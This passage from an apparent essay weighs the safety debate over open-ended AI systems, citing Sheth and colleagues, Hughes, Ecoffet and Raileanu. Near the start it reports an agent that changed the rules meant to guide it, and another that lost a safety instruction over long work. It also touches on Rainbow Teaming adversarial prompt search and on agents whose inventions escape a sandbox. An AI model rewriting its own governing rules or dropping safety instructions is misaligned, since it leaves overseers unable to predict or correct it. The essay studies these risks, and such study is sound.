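The first case is weak evidence of a danger specific to open-endedness, because the agent had an ordinary task and lost a safety instruction, which could happen to any agent that works for long enough. The second case is much closer to such a danger. The agent changed the rules that were supposed to guide it, so checking it the day before the change would have helped its user little in predicting its behavior over the following weeks.

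In the Rainbow Teaming fine-tuning experiment, the trained model resisted the old prompts far better than those found by a new search, which showed a similar weakness in one-off tests. If the model also keeps changing, a developer would have to repeat the search after every significant change, and a fixed grid would still miss any new behaviour outside its categories.

### How far apart are the two sides?

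The leading supporters of open-endedness do not appear to have published a direct reply to Sheth and colleagues, but the case for open-endedness implies one answer. A system that stops learning becomes brittle as the world changes, including when attackers change their methods. Biological evolution, which has no fixed goal, regularly produces organisms that thrive in places their ancestors never saw. On this view, open-endedness could make AI systems more robust.

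That answers only part of the objection. A system that copes well with new situations can still pursue a bad goal in them, and its robustness then makes things worse. Supporters are mainly concerned with whether a system keeps working, while critics are more concerned with whether people can still direct it.

The two sides overlap in other respects, and it seems that someone can want open-ended AI and also want a way to slow it down. Hughes signed "Pacing the Frontier", and in the comment akrolsmir preserved, he wrote that pacing progress towards automated AI research would give people time to understand its effects on society. Ecoffet, who had raised the question of control six years earlier, also signed.

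The practical disagreement is about whether deployment or further development must wait until the risks are addressed. Sheth and colleagues called the first version of their paper *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. The current version appeared at ICML 2026, where Raileanu gave her invited talk, under a new title that makes safety a condition of deployment. Yet in stating their position, they write that the risks must be addressed "before further development". Requiring safety before deployment would let a laboratory build and study open-ended agents as long as it kept them contained, while requiring it before further development could stop much of the research that Raileanu's team exists to do.

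Even the milder demand is hard to apply to agents that do AI research. A laboratory might never release such an agent to the public but still train its next model with a learning algorithm the agent invented. The rule would not cover that use if "deployment" means release to customers, but if it includes any use whose results leave the sandbox, the rule would apply as soon as the agent discovered something worth using.
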